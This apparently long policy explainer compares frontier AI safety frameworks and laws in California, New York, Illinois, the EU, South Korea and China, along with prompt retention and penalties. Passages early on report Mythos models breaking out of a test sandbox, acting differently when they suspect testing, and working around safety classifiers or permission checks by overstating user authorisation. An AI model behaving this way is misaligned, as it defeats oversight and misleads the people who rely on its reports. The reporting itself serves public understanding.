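Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house. It also uses outside evaluators, whose findings contribute to the launch decision but don't bind it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as did Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

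The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of them solvable only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. On its face, this is a thirteen-fold improvement in five months.

But the two 5.2 models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. A model that suspects this may behave better than it would in real use, so some of the improvement could be an artefact of testing. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it supplements such tests with monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts.

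Monitoring has found behaviour that a single test would probably miss. In internal use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. All cases of this kind made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which would still allow up to 1,000 cases in ten million completions. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

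### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

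OpenAI's staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must disclose publicly that it has done so. Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to meet a fixed standard on its own.

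Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company runs "early warning" evaluations to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and a corporate governance body reviews it before an external launch. For some levels of AI research ability, the body also reviews the safety case before large-scale internal use.

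The basic procedure at all three companies is therefore to set a threshold, test against it, write up the protections and ask senior people to decide, without giving any outsider a veto.

### How a result changes who gets the model

Anthropic first responded to this kind of finding by not making Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because of the large increase in capability. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

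In June, Anthropic made its next model available to everyone by releasing two versions with identical weights, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that Fable has extra classifiers that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while trusted partners get Mythos with the relevant safeguards lifted. A pre-release finding can therefore lead a developer to release two products instead of withholding the model.

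When a classifier flags a request to Fable, an older, weaker model answers it. For Fable 5.2, that model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, though the underlying model was far more capable at them. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

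Safety then depends on the classifiers, because anyone who gets past them has access to something close to Mythos. External testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on every kind of forbidden request. Anthropic describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Access to Mythos has widened with each version. Project Glasswing, the programme for defenders of critical software, grew from about 50 partners to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries around the launch of Mythos 5. By November, organisations could apply through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Any Claude Enterprise customer can also use Mythos 5.2 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. "Limited access" now restricts who can ask the model any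 question they choose, but thousands of other companies may benefit from what it finds.

Mythos 5.2, which has restricted access, isn't always much more capable than the undesignated Opus 5.5. On a benchmark of 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos rediscovered 89.6% and Opus with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Benchmarks of known flaws may understate the gap, since finding a bug is easier than building an attack on it. A customer could use Opus to get fairly close to Mythos's performance on this one task if the safeguards allowed it.

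OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed a similar course. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model where that work didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing it to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limits the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

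OpenAI's system allows the company to sell a model rated "Critical" if its safeguards are strong enough, and OpenAI judged that they were.

### How California makes the promises binding

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests models against them, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. It must also explain how the developer responds to incidents and manages risks from using a model internally. The developer decides what the framework says on each of these topics, but a company that writes "we will run test X before every launch" is then legally required to do so.

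Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic deliberately kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary policy separate from this plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking an RSP promise therefore doesn't by itself break the law unless the framework contains the same promise.

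SB 53 still applies to some of what Anthropic publishes under its RSP, because it also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. If Anthropic published a Risk Report that it knew to be false, California could challenge it even though no law required the report.

The two documents also define catastrophe differently. SB 53 covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, if a model contributes in one of the ways the law lists, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon. The RSP covers existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage would be double SB 53's damage threshold but might not count as a catastrophe under the RSP.

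A developer must publish a transparency report with basic product details when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report.

Before the bill became law, Anthropic described these reports as coming before deployment. The enacted text also allows a developer to publish them when it deploys the model. Anthropic dated its June card the day Fable 5 went on sale, so outsiders had no time to read the 319 pages and object before customers had the model.

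Releasing a model to a few partners can count as deployment. California's exemption for evaluation access probably doesn't cover a Glasswing partner, because the partner uses Mythos to find flaws in its own software. If a developer gives a model to trusted partners for real work on 1 March and sells it to the public on 1 April, its report is due by 1 March.

A developer must review its framework every year and can change it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. As Anthropic wrote when it announced its framework, SB 53 ensures companies can't abandon such commitments "quietly", but they can still abandon one if they disclose and explain the change.

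### Incident deadlines and audits in three states

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* gave loss of control over a model and leaked weights as examples of what developers must report. The enacted definition is narrower. Both count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The other two kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

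A serious event can therefore fall outside the reporting duty. If a model broke into another company's database and copied its records, causing $5 million in damage but hurting nobody, the developer might not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer. Anthropic's September card describes a milder case, in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it shouldn't have. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and disclosed it "for transparency".

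New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. If a developer discovers and confirms an incident on the morning of 1 March 2027, it has until 4 March to report it to New York and until 16 March to report it to California. A company subject to both laws will in practice work to the shorter deadline.

The New York legislature passed a stricter version of the law in June 2025. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let the state challenge the release decision itself. Later amendments, agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, replaced the prohibition with duties close to California's. Summaries from 2025 may describe the prohibition as current law.

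Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, unlike California's SB 53 and the amended New York law. The Illinois disclosure duty begins in 2027 and the framework duty in 2028. Auditors presumably can't check whether a company followed its Illinois framework until it has to have one, so the audits are unlikely to produce much evidence before 2028.

The quality of audits will also depend on who is available to do them. Anthropic wants external reviewers who understand how evaluations can mislead and whose income doesn't depend on AI companies, but it writes in the RSP that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for the work. An auditor who doesn't understand evaluations could confirm that a company held the meetings its framework promised but miss a badly designed biology test.

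### Records of tests and incidents, not of prompts

None of the three state laws requires a developer to store what its users type. SB 53's record-keeping rule applies to the developer's own documents. A company may redact a published framework or report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted information, including the model's full risk assessment, for five years. By comparison, an Anthropic customer's prompts may be deleted after 30 days.

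Large developers also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries cover models the public may not know about, and the state keeps them confidential. They also do not cover what customers write.

Incident reporting could give developers some reason to keep prompts. California asks for the incident's date, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A developer can provide all of this without attaching a transcript. But the developer's investigators would want the conversation to find out what happened, and under zero data retention they might have only a classifier score.

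The developer would not violate SB 53 by having no transcript to consult, because it only has to report what it knows. After a serious incident, a court order or another law might require it to preserve any text it still had, and Anthropic's legal exception to deletion covers such cases. A provider that cites SB 53 as its reason for storing every prompt by default overstates what the statute requires.

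### Can outsiders hold developers to standards they wrote themselves?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 holds companies to their commitments, but objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group argues that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

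A developer can also choose an easy standard or change a hard one. Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between February and July 2026. On 26 May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it released Mythos 5 and judged that the model didn't cross that threshold. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models and acknowledged that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

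Nothing in the published record shows that Anthropic changed the wording so that the model would pass, and the old wording might have led to the same result. But if a company can change its criteria two weeks before it decides whether its own model meets them, outsiders have to place a good deal of trust in it. Anthropic seems to accept the general point, because it writes in the RSP that its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is adequate.

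California can't easily tighten the standards by regulation. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general make rules about the law's definitions, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the final version leaves the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature. Developers will keep their discretion over what their frameworks contain until lawmakers pass another bill.

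Defenders of the law reply that people can check a published promise, and the Fable 5 card gives some support for this. On 10 June, the blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to a passage about a safeguard that made the model less useful to people building rival AI systems. He pointed out that users would have had no way to tell that it was operating. The next day Anthropic updated the card to describe a changed safeguard, which hands such requests to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do.

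Anthropic doesn't say that the criticism caused the change, though the timing suggests it did. Readers could find the problem without special access because the company had written it down. They couldn't check a biology evaluation that way. To challenge the finding on novel weapons, a reader would need the test materials, the model without its safeguards and rare expertise. Publication therefore helps outsiders check what a company has decided to do more than whether its measurements are right.

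Whistleblowers can fill part of that gap. SB 53 protects employees who report certain catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. Anthropic also shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, so quite a few people would know if the public version left out an inconvenient result.

Ziosi and colleagues, in the November Carnegie study, are more hopeful about SB 53 than its critics are. They describe its approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can check their claims. This describes the law's aim better than the powers it grants. California receives documents and incident reports, but the law doesn't set up an inspection programme or give the state a right to rerun a company's tests.

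The study shows that implementation is still at an early stage. More than ten months after the law took effect, the study was advising California on how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should triage incident information. It also recommends that the state strengthen its ability to evaluate and ensure that it hears enough about serious incidents. The state may well not be hearing enough now, because the reporting duty excludes most break-ins where nobody is hurt.

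Some of the study's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the answer. Two of its writers have moved, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Michael Chen to the California office that receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, is now at OpenAI. The study discloses all of this, and some movement is inevitable because so few people understand frontier AI. But it means the companies, their regulator and the experts who assess them draw on the same small pool of people.

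Starting 1 January 2027, the emergency services office must publish an annual summary of incident reports. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, so it won't show whether a particular company kept its promises. A very low total could mean that little went wrong, or that most problems didn't meet the definition of an incident.

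## What do the European Union, South Korea and China require?

Neither the EU nor South Korea requires providers to store what users type or developers to get official approval before releasing a model. China requires providers to pass a security assessment before launch, but only for services offered to the public, and regardless of how capable the model is.

| Rules | What triggers them | Must the provider store prompts? | Review before release | Processing inside the territory |
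|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding) | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | No | The provider evaluates the model; no official approval | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same, if the provider has signed | No, though logging is a suggested method | Full risk assessment, normally with outside evaluators | Not required |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (binding) | A model above the compute threshold | No | No official approval | Not required |
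| China's generative AI rules (binding) | A public service that can influence opinion | Network logs for at least six months; full prompts unclear | Security assessment and filing | No general rule, but foreign models are hard to file |

The United Kingdom still relies on voluntary testing, in which its AI Security Institute examines models by agreement with their developers.

### What the AI Act makes compulsory

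Articles 52 to 55 of the AI Act set out the duties for these models, according to the 2024 text in the Council of the EU's register. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them.

| Duty | Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | 52(1) | Tell the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will |
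| Technical documentation | 53(1)(a) | Keep an up-to-date record of training, testing and evaluation results, and supply it on request |
| Evaluation | 55(1)(a) | Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks, and document the tests |
| Risk mitigation | 55(1)(b) | Assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model |
| Incident reporting | 55(1)(c) | Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" |
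| Cybersecurity | 55(1)(d) | Protect the model and the machines it runs on |

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Anthropic's Fable models came out in 2026, so they get no extra time.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the amended law, also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Customers in Europe should therefore be able to look up whether a model is covered, which they can't do under the American executive order. If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

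The European Commission's *Article 53* excuses free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. According to press accounts, the American framework excludes open models altogether.

A company outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Under Article 54(3)(b), the representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. This documentation describes the model, not customers' conversations.

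Articles 53 and 55 don't name particular tests, set a number of days for reporting an incident, or state that the evaluation must be finished before release. However, a provider that first assessed its model's risks after launch would have a hard time showing that it had mitigated them.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left these duties unchanged. In Articles 51 to 56, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced only Article 56(6), on assessing codes of practice. The Commission now judges whether a code covers the duties, which the AI Office previously did with a board of national representatives. The postponements reported this year apply to other parts of the Act, mainly the rules on high-risk systems.

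### What the voluntary Code adds

Much of the missing detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Its safety and security chapter sets out ten commitments. The Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models.

A provider doesn't have to sign the Code. Article 55(2) lets it rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, and a provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. However, the Code's objectives state that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

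Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The first three also appear in American companies' frameworks, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's have no threshold for the fourth.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This is stricter on paper than California's law, which requires a developer to follow its framework but doesn't require the framework to rule out a dangerous release. The practical difference is smaller because each signatory defines "acceptable" for itself, within limits set by Measure 4.1. The signatory's risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached. The signatory must also include a safety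 margin and justify the whole scheme to the AI Office.

The Code's security commitment requires signatories to protect unreleased weights against insiders and against outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million trying to steal them. The Code doesn't name foreign intelligence services, which have far more money, so each signatory has to decide whether to plan for them.

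### The Model Report and the launch date

Commitment 7 requires signatories to write a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would fail, and how the company decided to proceed. It must also include all relevant evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples are useful because an expert who reads them can sometimes tell that a test measured the wrong thing, which a table of scores would not show.

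Measure 7.7 gives the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The company can't redact the report unless national security law requires redaction. The company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report immediately and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

Suppose an American developer plans to launch a model in Europe on 1 March 2027. The developer has signed the Code but does not yet have a safety framework or outside evaluators.

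| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2026 | The developer learns that its training run will pass the compute threshold | |
| 19 October | Last day to notify the Commission | Article 52(1), binding |
| 16 November | Last day to approve its safety framework, four weeks after notification | Measure 1.1, voluntary |
| 4 January 2027 | A public call for evaluators opens, for 20 business days | Appendix 3.5, voluntary |
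| 1 February | Evaluators begin 20 business days of testing | Appendix 3.4, voluntary |
| 1 March | Launch; the AI Office has the Model Report | Measure 7.7, voluntary |
| 22 March | Last day for a delayed full report | Measure 7.7, voluntary |

The two 20-day periods are examples in the Code rather than fixed minimums, and a developer with regular evaluators can skip the public call. The framework must also be ready at least two weeks before launch, but in this case the other deadline comes first.

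Under this timetable, the company does not have to wait for the AI Office to read the report before launching the model. If the company delivers the full report late, officials may not get all the test results until three weeks after customers have the model, though the interim report must already explain why the company considers the risks acceptable. In the American review, by contrast, officials get the model itself before anyone else does, but only if the developer volunteers.

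After launch, a signatory must update the report if something undermines its reasoning, such as a serious incident or a large increase in the model's abilities. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Anthropic has been releasing a new Fable model roughly every ten weeks, so the AI Office would probably learn about Anthropic's best models more often from new reports than from updates.

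The Code gives the public less evidence than it gives officials. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, with commercial secrets removed, and each company decides how much is necessary. California, by contrast, requires a public report on every new frontier model but gives its regulator few means of checking it.

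### Outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

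Under the Code's strict definition of independence, an evaluator can't depend on the company financially or be under its control in reaching conclusions. If Anthropic is right that no well-established organisations do this work, companies may use the second exception quite often.

It isn't clear how a developer that releases models quickly will use the first exception. A new model counts as similarly safe only if it scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Fable 5.2 was better than Fable 5.1, so Anthropic would have to show that the improvement didn't materially increase the risk of, say, cyberattacks. That would be awkward to argue because Anthropic markets the model partly on its skill with software.

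The appendix also contains the Code's only direct restriction on keeping prompts. A signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of these evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. The rule protects the test, because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to answer them. An evaluator checking a future Fable model therefore can't use an ordinary account with 30-day retention unless it expressly agrees to that retention.

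After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code allows a company to store the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the company can't train on their prompts without permission.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code sets numerical deadlines for the Act's "without undue delay" requirement. Under Measure 9.3, these run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

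| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

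These categories are broader than California's. A developer whose model stole another company's records without hurting anyone might have nothing to report in California, but under the Code it would probably have to report within five days. It has to report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach.

The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the deadline for reporting a data breach. The most likely reason is that officials can still contain an attack on a power grid or a theft of model weights if they hear about it quickly.

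### Do the EU's rules justify keeping prompts?

A provider can reasonably argue that they do. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from the *use* of a model, and a company can't assess those without watching how people use it. The recitals to the Code go further, warning that information about an incident is often scattered and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of it. They give this as the reason to set up record-keeping beforehand. Measure 9.2 then calls for a root cause analysis that includes the inputs behind the model's harmful outputs, which a company would struggle to write if it deleted every prompt immediately.

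But no article or measure requires the company to keep them. Samwald and colleagues list "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis" as one of eleven examples of monitoring after release, alongside bug bounties and user feedback. Monitoring inputs and outputs is also among the examples of safety measures, but a real-time classifier that stores nothing would fit that description. Incident reports need only contain what the company knows, and the company can note that some information is missing.

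The Code also pushes signatories to use the best available methods, since its recitals say that appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art. If monitoring across many requests proves much better at catching attackers, a signatory that can't do it may eventually look negligent. That would be a reason to have such monitoring, which a provider could do with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards or Private Safety Processing, but it wouldn't determine who should hold the text or for how long.

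Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Code in 2025. A year later, Anthropic kept every prompt to its best models for 30 days, while OpenAI still offered zero data retention to approved customers. The rules therefore leave the choice to the provider. A provider may cite the AI Act to explain why it needs some way to detect misuse, but the Act doesn't require it to keep prompts for 30 days, and it would still need a legal basis under the GDPR to do so.

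The Code sets retention periods much longer than 30 days. Signatories keep technical documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market (Measure 10.1) and records of serious incidents for at least five years (Measure 9.4). Only the five-year rule could cover customers' text, because a prompt that helped cause an incident is part of the relevant information. Five years is longer than the two years that Anthropic's general policy allows for flagged conversations. If a customer's stolen account was used in an attack, the prompts from that account might stay on file until the early 2030s.

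### South Korea's safety duties

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of systems above the compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Operators must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which specifies how to do the work and report it.

The duties resemble a shorter version of Article 55 of the European act. The Korean article doesn't require outside evaluators, give the ministry power to approve a model before launch, or set a period for keeping users' prompts. A large foreign developer without an office in Korea has to appoint a domestic agent, whose tasks include submitting the safety results, but the Korean Act doesn't require the developer to run its model there.

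When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year, which means until at least 22 January 2027. This grace period suspends only the penalties, so a covered developer should already be doing the assessments. It is less clear how detailed they need to be, because Digital Policy Alert found that the final decree left out the draft's safety provisions. Until the ministry's practice becomes clearer, a developer that already writes a Model Report for the AI Office could sensibly start from that report when preparing its Korean submission.

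### China's assessment and filing before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover models that a company builds for its own research or internal use, however powerful.

Article 17 adds two duties for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice includes most general chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators have treated the assessment and a separate filing of the generative service as conditions for opening it to the public, although Article 17 doesn't explicitly require providers to complete both duties before launch, and the older rules on algorithms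 allow ten working days after a service starts to file. The provider applies through the regulator's provincial office. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has filed can usually go through a lighter registration.

The assessment mostly tests the service's answers. Under TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, providers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. At least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a provider couldn't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

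Under these measures, a small, weak chatbot that answers questions about politics therefore needs an assessment, while a model that can break into well-defended networks doesn't need one if its developer uses it only in-house. The American executive order uses a cyber benchmark, so it would cover the second model but not the first. Each government has targeted the models it worries about most, with little overlap between them.

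### China's log rules

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The logs record how the network operates and any security events, with details such as connection times and addresses. The most natural reading is that they don't have to include the text of every prompt.

Other rules come closer to covering the text of conversations. The 2018 provisions on security assessments for services that can influence opinion require a provider to have measures for retaining account details, times, network addresses and records of information that users *publish*. That wording fits social network posts better than private chatbot conversations, though a cautious provider might keep both. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with the service must keep the relevant records and report the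 user to the authorities.

Article 11, by contrast, forbids providers from unlawfully retaining inputs and usage records that can identify a user, and from collecting personal information they don't need. A provider in China must therefore keep network logs and records of any wrongdoing it finds, but has no clear instruction about ordinary prompts. The six-month retention period for network logs is about six times Anthropic's default for a Covered Model, but the logs may contain far less than the data Anthropic keeps.

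The Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data in mainland China. The Interim Measures contain no general rule that a model must process requests there, but the filing requirement has much the same effect for public services. TC260-003 instructed providers who build on another company's foundation model to use one that the authorities have on file. A Chinese company that wanted to offer the public a chatbot based on Claude or GPT would not meet that requirement, wherever the servers were.

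## What happens when a duty is not met?

The consequences depend on who failed to meet the duty. A provider can cut off a customer almost immediately under its contract, but a state attorney general or the European Commission must first build a case against a developer. By early December 2026, none of them appears to have imposed a penalty under the frontier-model laws. The harshest action of the year, the US export-control directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, did not enforce any of those laws.

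### Sanctions against customers

A customer who won't accept retention normally can't call a Covered Model, because the platform's settings block the request. Sanctions can follow when a customer has access and a classifier flags its use of the model. The provider or cloud company may then investigate the stored text and can suspend the account if it concludes that the customer broke the rules.

Suspension can hurt people who did nothing wrong. A software company may serve 10,000 users through one Google Cloud project, and if one of them tries to write malware, Google may act against the whole project. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe a partial remedy, introduced on 11 November. The company can attach an anonymous ID for each user to its requests, which helps Google act against only the user responsible. The IDs work with Google's own Gemini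 and Veo models. The notes don't mention Claude, so a company that resells Fable through Google may not get the same protection.

Withdrawing zero data retention (ZDR) has the same effect as suspension for a bank that can't lawfully let a provider keep its text. OpenAI has to give written notice before withdrawing ZDR, while Anthropic can end its temporary exception at any time. Neither company has to prove misconduct to an outsider first.

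A customer that thinks a flag was a mistake must either persuade the provider or sue for breach of contract. A lawsuit is hard to win if the terms give the provider wide discretion, and the customer would be without the model in the meantime. A company that depends on a Covered Model should negotiate a named contact and a deadline for reviewing suspensions before it needs them.

### When a provider breaks its promise

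Suppose a provider promises to delete a law firm's prompts after 30 days but keeps them for 90. If the firm finds out, it can demand deletion, end the contract and claim damages for any loss it can prove. Commercial software contracts commonly cap the provider's liability, often at a year's fees. A firm that pays $300,000 a year and spends $2 million notifying clients and handling their complaints might recover only $300,000.

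European data-protection authorities have stronger powers. Under the GDPR, they can inspect a company, order it to erase data and forbid further processing. They can also fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. It is unsettled whether Anthropic is a controller or a processor when it keeps text for safety monitoring on the agreed terms. The question is easier to answer when a provider breaks those terms, because Article 28(10) treats a processor that decides for itself how to use the data as a controller for that use.

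Under HIPAA, the US health department can penalise a vendor directly for mishandling patient data. For other data, the main federal authority is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had kept users' pictures after telling them it would delete the pictures when they closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete the photos and the facial-recognition models it had built with them, but imposed no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice of this kind, only for breaking an order that results from it. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation under their own consumer laws.

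No authority appears to have acted against Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud company over how it keeps or deletes text from these models.

### Does anyone outside check deletion?

No outside body appears to publish checks that prompts are deleted on time or that the access logs are complete. Anthropic's log prevents its reviewers from hiding what they have opened, but Anthropic holds the log. Some customers can get a record of access to their own data, which would help them spot an unexpected reader but wouldn't prove that every copy had been deleted.

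Security audits help a little, because an auditor who certifies a company's controls may check a sample of deletion jobs to confirm that they ran. Customers can usually read the auditor's report only under a confidentiality agreement, and a hospital can't use it to find out what happened to one patient's record. The GDPR also requires a processor's contract to allow audits, but large cloud companies usually offer a third-party report instead of letting each customer inspect their systems. The Illinois audits and the auditors promised under the White House Accord will examine safety controls, but the published terms don't extend their work to deletion.

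Customers who hold their own records under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are in a better position because they can delete the text themselves. They still have to trust that the monitoring software sent nothing else out.

### Penalties for developers

| Jurisdiction | Who enforces | Powers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney general | Civil lawsuit | $1 million per violation |
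| New York, from January 2027 | Attorney general; an office in the financial regulator oversees the law | Civil lawsuit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Probably the attorney general | Probably a civil lawsuit | Developers should take the figure from the act |
| European Union | European Commission, through the AI Office | Demand information, test the model, require changes, restrict or recall it, fine the provider | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
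| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Demand documents, investigate, order corrections | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

In California, a large frontier developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

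SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations. If a developer skips the same promised test before four launches, the attorney general could argue for four violations and $4 million in penalties, and the developer would presumably argue for one violation.

For the hypothetical firm with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $60 million, 60 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, which could cost the firm more than the fine. Before fining a provider, the Commission has to send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

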